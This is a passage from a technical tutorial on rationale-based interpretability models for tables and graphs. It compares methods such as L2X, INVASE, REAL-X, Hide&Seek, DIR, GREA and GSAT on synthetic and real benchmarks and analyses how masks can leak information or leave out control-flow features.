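The order of columns is usually arbitrary, so a contiguity penalty would favour columns that happen to stand next to each other. A builder can drop the penalty or replace it with one on groups of related columns, such as six monthly bills:

λ₁ · Σ zⱼ + λ_G · Σ (1 for each group with at least one selected column)

If λ_G is twice λ₁, the penalty is 5λ₁ for three columns from one group and 9λ₁ for three columns from three groups. The selector therefore tends to choose columns from only a few topics, much as the 2016 model tends to return phrases.

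Columns that together encode one fact should share a single mask value. For example, a network often receives a person's marital status as several zero-or-one columns.

Correlated columns cause a harder problem because one can stand in for another. *TabNet*, a 2021 paper on a neural network for tables, notes that a person's education can be guessed from their occupation, or their gender from a "relationship" column. The exclusion guarantee covers only the values in an unselected column, so a lending model whose rationale leaves out gender may still receive it through the word "husband" in the "relationship" column.

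If two columns are nearly identical, the objective favors neither, so the choice may depend on the random seed. The selector can also use the choice to signal its own guess at the label to the predictor, with no extra penalty. For example, it could show this month's bill for likely defaulters and last month's for everyone else.

### What a blank means in a table

*An Additive Instance-wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) filled unselected columns with either random noise or the column's mean, because zero can be an ordinary value in a table. It then measured how often an existing classifier's prediction stayed the same.

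The filling changed the results a lot. On census data, where the task was to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, the three columns that INVASE ranked highest preserved the answer for 81.9% of people when the other columns were filled with means, but only 67.9% when they were filled with noise. Of two other explanation methods, MAPLE beat LIME by 91.7% to 86.6% with means but lost by 81.5% to 83.3% with noise. Comparisons between selectors are therefore hard to interpret unless they all use the same filling.

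Practitioners often rescale each numeric column to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Replacing an unselected value with zero is then the same as replacing it with the column's mean, so an unselected value looks the same as an average one. For categorical columns, Chen and colleagues suggest representing each category as a vector and setting the vector to zero when the column is not selected.

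### L2X and INVASE on tables

L2X and INVASE are the usual starting points for tables, although Chen and colleagues tested L2X on tables only with synthetic data. In one of their tests, a column with values around −3 or 3 determined which four of the other nine columns set the label. L2X ranked the correct columns better than five other explanation methods. L2X selects the same number of columns, k, for every row. This did no harm in the test because k was five and every row had exactly five correct columns, but in real tables the number of relevant columns usually varies by row.

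INVASE lets the number of selected columns vary. After training, it selects each column whose selection probability exceeds 0.5. During training, a baseline network that sees every column helps distinguish a bad selection from a patient who is hard to diagnose. If the predictor's loss on one patient is 0.50 and the baseline's is 0.45, the difference of 0.05 estimates how much hiding the unselected columns increased the loss.

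*Explaining by Removing* (2020) treats INVASE's own predictor as the model INVASE explains, because that predictor learns from the true labels rather than another model's outputs. INVASE therefore fits the select-then-predict design more closely than L2X does. *Uncertainty-aware INVASE* (2021) adapts the method to breast cancer diagnosis.

### Measurements over time

Hospital monitors and bank accounts produce a table for each person, with one row per time step. The natural unit is one variable at one time, such as heart rate at 3 p.m. Five vital signs measured hourly for a day give 120 units and about 10³⁶ masks. Grouping the hours into six-hour blocks reduces this to 20 units and about a million masks.

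Time has an order, so the switch penalty becomes useful again, but only along each variable:

λ₂ · Σ |z(v, t) − z(v, t−1)|

Here v is the variable and t is the time step. The penalty favours a continuous stretch of heart rate over scattered hours, without connecting heart rate to whichever variable is in the next column. Hiding a single hour removes little information, because the hours on either side nearly determine it.

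Missing values in medical records can also be informative, because a doctor may order a test only when worried about a patient. Many tables have an extra column that marks whether someone took the measurement. The mask needs to hide that column along with the measurement, or the column will still reveal to the predictor that the doctor ordered the test.

### Control-flow features

A control-flow feature determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, in patients with chest pain. If troponin is abnormal, heart imaging helps predict whether the patient will survive. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A doctor would want to see troponin in the rationale either way.

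The standard benchmark builds such a feature into synthetic tables, so the correct rationale is known for every row. It has 11 independent columns, X1 to X11, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The probability that the label is 1 is 1/(1 + e^U), and U comes from one of three formulas:

- A: U = X1 · X2
- B: U = X3² + X4² + X5² + X6² − 4
- C: U = −10 sin(0.2 · X7) + |X8| + X9 + e^(−X10) − 2.4

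The datasets Syn1, Syn2 and Syn3 use A, B and C respectively throughout. In the other three, the sign of X11 chooses the formula.

| Dataset | X11 negative | X11 zero or positive | Correct columns per row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syn4 | A | B | 3 or 5 |
| Syn5 | A | C | 3 or 5 |
| Syn6 | B | C | 5 |

X11 is the only column that belongs in every rationale in Syn4 to Syn6. Anyone rebuilding the benchmark should use the published code, because *Hide&Seek* found that formula C in the earlier papers doesn't match it. For example, the papers have sin(2 · X7) where the code has sin(0.2 · X7).

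Joint training tends to produce a selector that leaves X11 out. For example, formula B applies to a Syn4 row where X11 is 0.7, so a faithful selector would mark X3, X4, X5, X6 and X11. But the selector can read X11 itself and mark only X3 to X6. The predictor learns that formula B applies whenever those four columns are visible, so it predicts just as well without X11, and the penalty is lower by λ.

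Jethani and colleagues prove a lemma about labels generated by a tree, where control-flow features choose the branch and each branch ends in a formula that uses its own distinct set of columns. If the penalty grows with each selected column, the preferred solution of joint training leaves out the features that appear only in the branching decisions.

They then measured how often each method selected X11. The last two columns give accuracy on Syn4.

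| Method | X11 selected, Syn4 (%) | Syn5 (%) | Syn6 (%) | Own accuracy (%) | Evaluator's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 70.1 | 68.6 |
| L2X | 24.3 | 31.2 | 61.5 | 67.1 | 68.4 |
| INVASE | 41.1 | 47.2 | 37.6 | 71.3 | 66.8 |
| BASE-X | 35.0 | 24.5 | 27.2 | 71.0 | 68.5 |

By the lemma, the jointly trained methods should never select X11. Jethani and colleagues attribute INVASE's higher rates to incomplete optimisation. L2X has no penalty, so its training does not discourage selecting X11 if k leaves room for it. Its highest rate was on Syn6, where k was 5 and every row has exactly five correct columns, while k was 4 on the other two datasets.

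On Syn4, BASE-X leaves out X11 in 65% of rows, yet an independent evaluator scores its selections within 0.1 points of REAL-X's. The gap is small because the visible columns still predict the label fairly well, and the labels are so noisy that even good models are right only about 70% of the time. Comparing the selections with the planted rationale reveals this failure, which accuracy alone would hide.

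On Syn4, 10.7% of the columns REAL-X selected were irrelevant, compared with 1.3% for INVASE. Jethani and colleagues think REAL-X selects the extra columns because its predictor has the harder task of working with random selections.

### Dropping the column in one case only

*Hide&Seek* proves a broader result that holds even when the branches use the same columns. For example, the label might depend on X1 · X2 when X11 is negative and on −X1 · X2 otherwise. Both branches use X1 and X2, so the predictor can't tell the branch from the presence of those columns. The selector can still keep X11 when it is negative and drop it when it is positive. The predictor then receives an exact zero in place of X11 and learns that this means X11 is positive.

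A zero can still mark a blank entry for X11, even though zero is an ordinary value for that feature, because a continuous measurement almost never equals exactly 0.

The proof compares an honest pair of networks with a slightly altered one:

1. Divide the possible values of the switch feature into regions, such as negative and positive, so that the label depends only on the region and the other features.
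2. Start from the honest selector, which always includes the switch feature, and alter it to leave the feature out in one region.
3. Alter the predictor to treat a blank in that position as a sign that the value lies in that region.
4. The predictions stay equally good, because the exact value within a region doesn't matter. The penalty falls by λ for every row in the region.

The altered pair can drop the feature in whichever region is most common. The benchmark's two signs are equally likely, so the pair leaves out X11 in 50% of rows. If a switch had three regions containing 60%, 30% and 10% of the rows, the rate would be 60%. The worst possible code leaves out the feature at least this often. Training may fail to find the code described here, and other codes can leave out the feature more often. For example, the solution from Jethani and colleagues' lemma never selects X11.

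### Blending each column with a random draw

Hide&Seek blends each value with a random draw from the same column so that masking doesn't leave a recognisable blank. The soft mask value is the real value's weight in the blend. If X11 is 1.2 and the random draw is −0.4, a mask value of 0.9 gives 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.1 × (−0.4) = 1.04, and a mask value of 0.1 gives −0.24. Both look like ordinary values of X11.

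Training involves no yes-or-no choice, so ordinary backpropagation works without the special gradient estimators. To report a rationale, Hide&Seek counts a column as selected if its mask value is above 0.5.

The training objective adds a penalty to the usual prediction loss:

−log q(y | z) + (λₜ / d) · Σ mⱼ, with λₜ = (t/T)² · λ_max

Here q is the predictor's probability for the correct label, z is the blended row, mⱼ is the mask value of column j, d is the number of columns, t is the current epoch and T is the last one. The penalty is 1% of its maximum a tenth of the way through training and 25% halfway through, so the networks can learn to predict before the selector has to use fewer columns.

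This gradual increase, which *Hide&Seek* calls annealing, has a large effect on the results. The table shows results for different powers of t/T, averaged over the six synthetic datasets.

| Power of t/T | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct columns found (%) | 38.3 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 98.5 | 98.9 |
| F1 of the selection | 44.5 | 82.9 | 97.3 | 96.7 | 95.4 |

A linear increase (a power of 1) lowers F1 by 14 points compared with the quadratic one. Hide&Seek differs from the older methods in its schedule, soft masks and filling, so the filling alone can't explain every difference in the results.

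### Results on the synthetic benchmark

*Hide&Seek* compared the methods using 10,000 training rows and 10,000 test rows. Each cell gives the percentage of correct columns that the method found, then the percentage of its selected columns that were wrong. The figures are medians of 20 runs. For each dataset, L2X's k was set to the largest number of correct columns.

| Dataset | Hide&Seek | REAL-X | INVASE | L2X |
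|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn1 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 9 | 100 / 0 | 30 / 70 |
| Syn2 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 4 | 100 / 0 | 75 / 25 |
| Syn3 | 99 / 0 | 82 / 1 | 91 / 0 | 43 / 57 |
| Syn4 | 99 / 4 | 98 / 15 | 90 / 4 | 44 / 65 |
| Syn5 | 97 / 3 | 88 / 9 | 83 / 1 | 53 / 57 |
| Syn6 | 98 / 4 | 91 / 4 | 90 / 9 | 53 / 47 |
| Run time | 5 s | 1 min 16 s | 78 min 52 s | 3 s |

On the three datasets with a switch, Hide&Seek and REAL-X selected X11 in every row in the median run. INVASE selected it in about 51% of rows and L2X in about 58%.

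INVASE's scores of 90, 83 and 90 are close to what we would expect from the 50% result. Leaving out X11 in the half of the rows that have five correct columns misses one-fifth of the correct columns in those rows, which lowers the average score by 10 points. Leaving it out in the half that have three misses one-third, which lowers the average by about 17 points. When the researchers corrected INVASE's selections of X11 by hand, the share of correct columns found rose to at least 99.8% on all three datasets.

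INVASE's first published results may already show the same pattern. In those results, which *Copula for Instance-wise Feature Selection and Ranking* (2023) reproduces, INVASE found 84.8% of the correct columns on Syn5 and 90.1% on Syn6. On Syn4 it found 99.8%, so it must have selected X11 almost always there, and training evidently doesn't always find the code.

More data doesn't solve the problem. With a million training rows, L2X improved from 44% to 83% on Syn4, but INVASE still found 90%, 84% and 90% on the three switch datasets. These were single runs, but a flaw in the objective explains the results better than a shortage of examples does.

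The run times cover training, prediction and selection. *Hide&Seek* attributes INVASE's slowness to its score-function training. INVASE also ran for 10,000 epochs, against 500 for Hide&Seek and REAL-X, and has about 100,000 trainable parameters, compared with 3,000 for Hide&Seek. Even 79 minutes is manageable for a single run on a table this small, but repeated runs and tuning become tedious.

### Correlated and additional columns

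As with neighbouring pixels, correlations between columns could make separately drawn replacements recognisable. If every pair of columns has a correlation of 0.9, the ten other columns predict a real X11 to within about 0.33 standard deviations. A randomly drawn replacement typically differs from that prediction by about 1.4 standard deviations.

Hide&Seek's predictor didn't seem to exploit this mismatch. The researchers repeated the benchmark with correlations from 0 to 0.9, and Hide&Seek still selected X11 in at least 99.4% of rows on average. It also had the best overall F1 of the methods they compared. INVASE's rate varied from 5.9% to 84.4%, with one run per setting and dataset. The lowest figure shows that a column can go missing more than 50% of the time.

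Another experiment used knockoffs, a statistical method for generating replacement columns that preserve correlations. Knockoffs should have been safer in theory, but on Syn6 the share of correct columns found fell from 98% to 89%.

Hide&Seek's lead shrinks when the table has many irrelevant columns. With 89 columns of noise added, its F1 was 66 on Syn4, 77 on Syn5 and 70 on Syn6. REAL-X scored 68 on all three. INVASE scored 53, 63 and 84, so it was clearly the best of the three on Syn6. Averaging the masks of ten Hide&Seek models, each trained on 90% of the columns, raised its scores to 73, 79 and 75.

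The same experiment shows that λ is hard to choose. On the 100-column version of Syn1, INVASE had an F1 of 0 with the λ that looked best during tuning, and an F1 of 100 with half that λ. Tuning judged each model by how well it predicted the label, since the correct columns are normally unknown. Someone building a model on real data could first plant a known rationale in a copy of the table and check which settings recover it.

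### Credit, housing and gene data

For a more realistic test, the researchers took records of 30,000 credit-card customers and generated new labels with the benchmark's formulas. Ten columns with credit limits, bills and payments replaced X1 to X10, and age replaced X11 as the switch. The values and their correlations are real, but the correct rationale is still known. The table gives F1 scores for the selections.

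| Labels | Hide&Seek | INVASE | REAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syn1 | 99 | 100 | 86 |
| Syn2 | 67 | 100 | 59 |
| Syn3 | 100 | 99 | 69 |
| Syn4 | 74 | 57 | 62 |
| Syn5 | 81 | 74 | 66 |
| Syn6 | 71 | 62 | 52 |

Hide&Seek is best on the three sets with a switch, but INVASE is best on Syn1 and, by a wide margin, on Syn2. The Syn2 labels depend on the bills from four consecutive months, which are highly correlated. Hide&Seek found only 67% of the correct columns on Syn2, yet it predicted the labels better than INVASE, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.885 against 0.863. (This measure is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.) Hide&Seek probably used other months' bills in place of the correct ones. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that a model has picked the right one of several correlated columns.

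Even where Hide&Seek leads, on Syn4 to Syn6, between 28% and 39% of the columns it selected were wrong. The real labels record whether customers defaulted, and no one knows the correct rationales for those customers. On these labels, Hide&Seek and INVASE predicted almost equally well, scoring 0.770 and 0.771, while REAL-X scored 0.756.

A similar test used Californian census data, with longitude as a switch between three regions. Hide&Seek's F1 was 88, compared with 83 for both INVASE and REAL-X. It found 97% of the correct columns, compared with 79% for REAL-X, but also selected more wrong ones.

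The last experiment covered 572 breast tumours of four molecular subtypes, with the activity of 100 genes as columns. Hide&Seek gave the highest average mask values to ESR1 (0.999) and CCNB2 (0.951), both of which earlier research had linked to breast cancer. REAL-X, INVASE and the explanation method SHAP also ranked these two genes highest, while L2X had neither in its top ten. The agreement is encouraging, but it concerns averages over patients, not the genes selected for any individual. Hide&Seek's tenth gene had an average mask value of 0.68, so many patients probably have ten or more genes in their rationale.

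### What a soft mask lets through

Hide&Seek's soft masks lose the exclusion guarantee and can let through a lot of information. For a normally distributed column with mask value m, the correlation between the real value and the blend is m/√(m² + (1 − m)²).

| Mask value | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported as selected | no | no | no | yes |
| Correlation with the real value | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.99 |

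A column just below the threshold is missing from the rationale, although the predictor receives a good deal of its information.

Yes-or-no columns, which are common in health and credit records, can be worse. Suppose the column contains zeros and ones and the mask value is always 0.3. Depending on the random draw, the blend is 0 or 0.7 when the real value is zero, and 0.3 or 1 when it is one. A flexible enough predictor could therefore recover every value of a column that the model reports as unselected. The synthetic benchmark can't reveal this because all its columns are continuous.

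The no-leakage argument in Hide&Seek depends on hard masks and fitted replacement values, but the experiments used soft masks and drew replacement values for each column separately. The high selection rate for X11 is the evidence against leakage, and it shows that the model did not leak through one particular code under those conditions. A builder who needs the exclusion guarantee should round the masks to zero or one and train a new predictor on independently chosen hard masks.

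*TabNet* also uses soft selection, and its paper contrasts this with L2X and INVASE. *DeepSelective* (2025) combines feature selection with data compression to predict patients' outcomes from electronic health records. The order of these steps matters in any such design. If compression comes first, each compressed value may mix several columns, so dropping one value would no longer remove a particular measurement.

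### Learning from marked columns

Wang and Bilgic avoid relying on the predictor alone to teach the selector. Their model learns from rows in which an expert has marked the relevant columns. It first trains the selector to reproduce the marks, then trains both networks together on

λₐ · (selection loss) + (1 − λₐ) · (prediction loss)

This gives the selector a direct reason to include a control-flow feature, provided that the expert marked it.

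Wang and Bilgic found no public table with columns marked by experts, so they simulated the experts. One simulated expert used a linear classifier and removed the least influential columns from each row until the classifier's answer changed. The other trained a decision tree and marked the columns on the path that led to its answer.

They also adapted Lei and colleagues' 2016 text model to tables as a baseline. The table shows results with the first kind of expert. The score is the average of the F1 for predicting the label and the F1 for selecting the marked columns.

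| Data | Columns | Marked per row | Selected by their model | Selected by the 2016 method | Their score | Score of the 2016 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers leaving a bank | 37 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 10.8 | 0.785 | 0.675 |
| Company bankruptcies | 64 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 30.1 | 0.701 | 0.567 |
| Lung disease in a health survey | 144 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 43.5 | 0.781 | 0.550 |

The comparison favours their model, because the 2016 method never received the marks. The score also does little to penalise large selections. On the bank data, an ordinary network that used all 37 columns scored 0.707, more than the 2016 method.

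The marks determine what the model learns to leave out. Each column on a decision path affects which branch the tree takes next, so the tree's marks normally include control-flow features. For one synthetic dataset, however, Wang and Bilgic removed the tree's first column from the marks, although every decision depended on it. Their model scored 0.946 on that dataset, largely by learning to reproduce rationales that omit this column. An expert who takes an obvious test result for granted, and so doesn't mark it, could teach a model the same omission.

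Their mask creates another channel for leakage. Unselected columns become exactly zero, so the exclusion guarantee holds, but each selected value is multiplied by any positive number the selector outputs. If a selected column always contains 1, the selector can use it to send the predictor any positive number, including a code for the label. Passing the selected columns' original values to the predictor would close that channel, though the choice of columns could still encode the label.

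## Building the model for graphs

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that connect them. In a molecule, the atoms are nodes and the chemical bonds are edges. Nitrobenzene, for example, is a ring of six carbon atoms plus a nitro group, which has one nitrogen and two oxygens. Without hydrogens, its graph has nine nodes and nine edges. In graph classification, every graph has one label, such as whether the molecule causes mutations. The rationale is a subgraph, such as the nitro group.

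The selector and the predictor are usually both graph neural networks. A graph neural network starts from a list of features for each node, such as the type of atom, and updates all the nodes in rounds:

new vector of v = update(old vector of v, sum of the old vectors of v's neighbours)

The update is a small network that all nodes share. Some versions take the mean or maximum instead of the sum. After the last round, the predictor pools the node vectors by adding or averaging them, then converts the result into a label. The selector converts the node vectors into a selection probability for each node or edge. Neither network depends on the order or number of nodes, so the same pair can process molecules of any size.

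Three designs show the main options. DIR comes from *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022), GREA from *Graph Rationalization with Environment-based Augmentations* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), and GSAT from *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* (Miao, Liu and Li, 2022).

### Selecting atoms or bonds

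A model that selects atoms keeps every bond between two selected atoms, while a model that selects bonds keeps the atoms at both ends. Bond selection therefore can't pick out a chlorine atom without the carbon next to it, and atom selection can't keep six ring atoms while dropping one of the bonds between them. Selecting nodes, such as atoms, works better when the evidence is in what the nodes are, and selecting edges, such as bonds, works better when it is in how the nodes connect.

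DIR selects edges. GREA selects nodes, partly because this takes less computation. GSAT can select either, and Miao and colleagues found node selection especially useful for molecules and large graphs.

The search is small for a typical molecule but grows quickly with the number of atoms. The molhiv dataset labels 41,127 molecules by whether they inhibit HIV replication. These molecules have 25.5 atoms on average, and a molecule with 25 atoms has about 34 million possible masks. The largest molecule has 222 atoms and about 7 × 10⁶⁶ possible masks.

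Software usually stores each bond twice, once in each direction. A selector that scores the two directions separately could keep one and drop the other, so averaging the two scores and making one choice per bond is safer.

### Connectedness and the budget

The natural replacement for the switch penalty counts the edges between selected and unselected nodes:

λ₂ · Σ |z(u) − z(v)|, summed over all edges (u, v)

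For a sentence, which is a path of words, this formula equals the 2016 penalty. Selecting the nitro group in nitrobenzene adds only λ₂, because a single bond joins it to the ring, while selecting three ring atoms that aren't bonded to each other can add 6λ₂. In a social network, however, selecting one person with 1,000 contacts could add 1,000λ₂, so the penalty needs a correction for nodes with many neighbours.

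Requiring the rationale to be a single connected piece would be risky, because the correct rationale can consist of separate pieces. Miao and colleagues built graphs whose label depends on whether they contain two or three copies of a house-shaped pattern, and a molecule can have several relevant groups far apart. The penalty above allows separate pieces, since two nitro groups add only 2λ₂. DIR, GREA and GSAT have no such term, and Liu, Zhao and colleagues observed that DIR's selected edges were often scattered across the molecule.

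A budget set as a share of the graph causes problems when graphs differ in size. A nitro group makes up a third of nitrobenzene but about 1.4% of a 222-atom molecule. DIR keeps a fixed share of the edges, for example 40%. The house pattern has six edges, which is 40% of a 15-edge graph. In a 60-edge graph, DIR would have to select 24 edges, and at least 18 of them would be outside the pattern.

Selecting a fixed number of nodes doesn't solve this either. Miao and colleagues point out that the group that makes a molecule insoluble may be a single chlorine atom or a structure with ten carbons. L2X inspired their method, but they dropped its limit of k features for this reason.

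### How unselected neighbours leak in

A graph neural network updates each node using information from its neighbours. If the network runs on the whole graph before the model applies the mask, the selected nodes already contain information from unselected ones.

Suppose the nodes of a path A–B–C–D–E start with the values a to e, and each update adds the neighbours' values to each node's own.

| Node | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
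|---|---|---|---|
| A | a | a + b | 2a + 2b + c |
| B | b | a + b + c | 2a + 3b + 2c + d |
| C | c | b + c + d | a + 2b + 3c + 2d + e |
| D | d | c + d + e | b + 2c + 3d + 2e |
| E | e | d + e | c + 2d + 2e |

Suppose the label depends only on whether e is 0 or 1, and all the other values are 0. Suppose also that the selector picks only C. If the mask comes after the second round, the predictor receives the value of e and classifies every graph correctly, although the rationale shows only C. If the mask comes first, C has no selected neighbours and its value remains c, so the predictor receives no information about e.

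A network with L rounds can carry information across up to L edges, as Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*. Four rounds are enough for the nitrogen in nitrobenzene to receive information from every other atom.

Setting the features of unselected nodes to zero doesn't fully exclude those nodes if their edges remain. Suppose the selector keeps A and C, and the model sets b, d and e to zero. After one round, B's value is a + c, and after two rounds, A's is 2a + c. The predictor never receives b, but it can still use the fact that an unselected node connects A and C. A graph's connections are part of the input, so the exclusion guarantee should cover them too.

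A model that keeps the guarantee could work as follows:

1. Run the selector on the whole graph and draw a hard mask.
2. Delete the unselected nodes and every edge that touches them.
3. Give the remaining nodes their original features, not the vectors that the selector computed.
4. Run the predictor on this smaller graph, starting from the first round.
5. Pool only the remaining nodes.

Step 3 needs care with molecules because datasets often describe an atom by its number of bonds or by whether it is in a ring. These features contain information about unselected neighbours before any network runs.

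Like dropped image patches, deleted nodes give the selector no gradient. For training with straight-through Gumbel-softmax, the model can instead multiply each message by the mask values of the nodes at both ends, and multiply the node vectors by the mask before summing them. With a hard mask, this gives the same output as deletion.

A simple test for this kind of leakage is to hold the mask fixed, change the features of an unselected node, and rerun the predictor. Any change in the output means the exclusion guarantee doesn't hold.

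### Rationales that survive a change of surroundings

DIR instead addresses the problem that the parts of the graph around the true evidence may also predict the label. For example, if most molecules with a certain active group come from one chemical family, the selector could pick the family's common skeleton instead of the group.

The idea behind DIR comes from a paper on text, *Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which proposed selecting evidence whose relationship to the label stays the same across environments, such as different brands of beer. Its example is a beer review whose passages on smell, palate and overall impression each predict the smell rating correctly 90% of the time. Only the smell passage influences the rating, while the overall passage reflects it and the palate passage is just correlated with it.

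Now take a second brand, for which 60% of the smell passages are positive instead of 50%.

| Passage | Correct when positive, second brand (%) | Correct when negative, second brand (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Smell | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Overall | 92.6 | 86.7 |
| Palate | 91.2 | 88.3 |

The three passages predict the rating equally accurately for the first brand, but only the smell passage has the same relationship to the rating for both brands. Chang and colleagues use this difference in training by adding a second predictor that receives the brand as well as the rationale. If the brand improves the predictions, the rationale's relationship to the rating differs between brands, and the selector receives a penalty that grows with the improvement.

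Graph datasets rarely come with environment labels, so DIR creates environments by recombining graphs:

1. The selector runs on the whole graph and scores every edge. It keeps the highest-scoring share as the rationale and stores the rest as the surroundings.
2. A second graph network reads the rationale, and a classifier predicts the label from it.
3. During training, DIR pairs the rationale with surroundings from other graphs. A second classifier makes its own prediction from those surroundings, which raises or lowers the first classifier's scores.
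4. DIR minimises the average loss plus λ times the variance of the loss across surroundings.

Suppose one rationale gives losses of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8 with three different surroundings, and another gives 0.4 each time. Both average 0.4. With λ = 1, the training objective is 0.48 for the first and 0.40 for the second, so minimizing it favors the stable rationale.

Wu and colleagues tested DIR on Spurious-Motif, a set of 18,000 synthetic graphs. Each graph attaches a motif (a cycle, a house or a crane) to a base (a tree, a ladder or a wheel), and the motif alone determines the label. In the most biased training set, 90% of the graphs with a given motif have the same type of base. The test graphs pair motifs and bases at random. DIR reached 39.9% accuracy, while an ordinary network reached 33.6%, about the same as random guessing among three classes.

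The gain is real but small, and the rationales were mostly wrong. On average, only 19% of DIR's five top-ranked selections belonged to the motif, and 26% did even when the training data had no bias. One likely difficulty is that DIR builds its environments from whatever its own selector left out, so a poor selector also creates poor environments. Chang and colleagues' method doesn't have this problem because its environments come from outside the model.

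At test time, DIR uses a hard mask, runs the second network on the subgraph alone and ignores the surroundings classifier. The exclusion guarantee therefore holds as long as the second network starts from the nodes' original features. This is worth checking in any implementation, because Azzolin, Longa and colleagues note that the features of extracted subgraphs are "derived from, but not necessarily identical to" the original features.

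Stability across surroundings doesn't prevent label leakage. DIR swaps the surroundings after the selector has chosen its edges, so if that choice encodes the label, no swap removes the encoding and the variance can be zero.

### GREA: mixing graphs as vectors

GREA also swaps surroundings, but it never builds a new graph. One network gives each node a mask value between 0 and 1. A second network runs on the whole graph and computes a vector for each node. GREA then calculates two sums:

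rationale vector = Σ m(v) · h(v)

surroundings vector = Σ (1 − m(v)) · h(v)

Here m(v) is the mask value of node v and h(v) is its vector. To create an extra training example, GREA adds one graph's rationale vector to another graph's surroundings vector and keeps the first graph's label. A batch of 128 graphs gives 127 such combinations per graph.

Training minimises the loss on the rationale vector alone, plus α times the average loss on the combinations. The selector also has a size penalty, β · |average mask value − γ|, where γ is the target share of nodes.

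Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested GREA on seven sets of molecules and four sets of polymers, the long-chain molecules that make up plastics. The polymer sets are small, with only 595 examples for oxygen permeability, and GREA's extra examples helped a lot there. The table shows R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average.

| | Oxygen permeability | Melting temperature |
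|---|---|---|
| DIR | 0.135 | 0.380 |
| DIR with GREA's replacement examples | 0.915 | 0.520 |
| GREA without replacement examples | 0.459 | 0.679 |
| GREA | 0.941 | 0.716 |

The exclusion guarantee fails in GREA for two reasons. The mask isn't hard at test time, so every node contributes at least a little to the rationale vector, and the second network mixes the nodes before the mask applies. Rounding the mask to zero or one would fix only the first problem, because in the five-node path GREA could select C alone and still use e.

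Liu, Zhao and colleagues attribute DIR's poor results to the loss of the atoms' "original contextual information" when it cuts out a subgraph. But the exclusion guarantee requires that loss, and the results in the table suggest that it accounts for only part of DIR's deficit. On oxygen permeability, adding replacement examples to DIR closed 97% of the gap to GREA, even though DIR still cut out subgraphs. On melting temperature, it closed only 42%, so cutting out subgraphs may well worsen results there.

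The GREA paper also compared the rationales that GREA and DIR selected for three polymers. GREA highlighted rings and methyl groups, which chemists associate with higher permeability, while DIR highlighted oxygen and nitrogen groups associated with lower permeability. This is weak evidence about how GREA predicts permeability, because a highlighted atom's vector also contains information about its neighbours.

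### GSAT: dropping edges at random

GSAT limits information by adding randomness instead of limiting the size of the rationale. Its selector gives each edge a probability p of being kept, and the model samples which edges to keep using Gumbel-softmax. The predictor then classifies the thinned graph. An edge that matters needs a high p, because the prediction gets worse whenever that edge is missing.

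The penalty on each edge is a Kullback–Leibler divergence that pulls p towards a fixed value r, usually 0.7:

p · log(p/r) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − r))

| Probability of keeping the edge | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty at r = 0.7 | 1.20 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

The penalty for always dropping an edge is more than three times the penalty for always keeping it. Training therefore leaves p near 0.7 for irrelevant edges and raises it towards 1 for important ones. To show a rationale, GSAT ranks the edges by p and highlights the top ones.

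The edge ranking is for the reader, and the predictor never receives the highlighted subgraph alone. Whether the model weights edges by p at test time or samples them, an edge with p = 0.7 still transmits information, so there is no guarantee that edges outside the subgraph cannot affect the prediction. The predictor also pools all the nodes, which remain when edges are removed. It could therefore still count the nitrogen atoms in a molecule even with a perfect hard mask on the edges.

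GSAT nevertheless found the planted patterns much more reliably than DIR. Miao and colleagues compared the two on Spurious-Motif using the same underlying network.

| Share of training graphs with the usual base | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary network (%) | 39.7 | 38.9 | 33.6 |
| Accuracy, DIR (%) | 45.5 | 43.4 | 39.9 |
| Accuracy, GSAT (%) | 53.3 | 56.5 | 53.1 |
| Top five selections in the motif, DIR (%) | 25.5 | 24.7 | 19.2 |
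| Top five selections in the motif, GSAT (%) | 51.9 | 50.3 | 41.6 |

Replacing GSAT's random selection with fixed weights equal to the probabilities lowered the area under the ROC curve for finding the motif from 0.72 to 0.55, close to chance, on the most biased data. But the choice of network affects accuracy more than the selection method does. PNA, a stronger graph network, reached 68.2%, 66.4% and 61.4% on the same three datasets without selection, and 68.7%, 64.4% and 57.0% with GSAT. On molhiv, adding GSAT changed the smaller network's score from 76.7 to 76.5 and PNA's from 78.9 to 80.2.

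Miao and colleagues also prove that the true rationale subgraph maximises GSAT's ideal objective if the subgraph determines the label and the label determines the subgraph (apart from independent noise). The objective is I(S; Y) − β · I(S; G), where S is the selected subgraph, Y the label and G the full graph. I(S; Y) measures how much information the selection gives about the label, and I(S; G) how much it gives about the graph.

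However, other selections can tie with the true subgraph. With two equally likely labels and no noise, the true subgraph carries one bit about the label and one bit about the graph, for a score of 1 − β. A selector that picks one meaningless node for "yes" and another for "no" also gets 1 − β, so the objective can score a code for the label as highly as real evidence.

| | DIR | GREA | GSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
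| Unit | Edge | Node | Edge or node |
| Size control | Fixed share of edges | Target for the average mask value | None |
| Hard mask at test time | Yes | No | No |
| Exclusion guarantee | Yes, with original node features | No | No |

A paper can use the word "rationale" for a method that doesn't provide the guarantee. For example, *Two Birds with One Stone* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses it for typical patterns that a model learns for each class. The classifier combines those patterns with a vector that summarises the entire input graph.

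### Testing faithfulness

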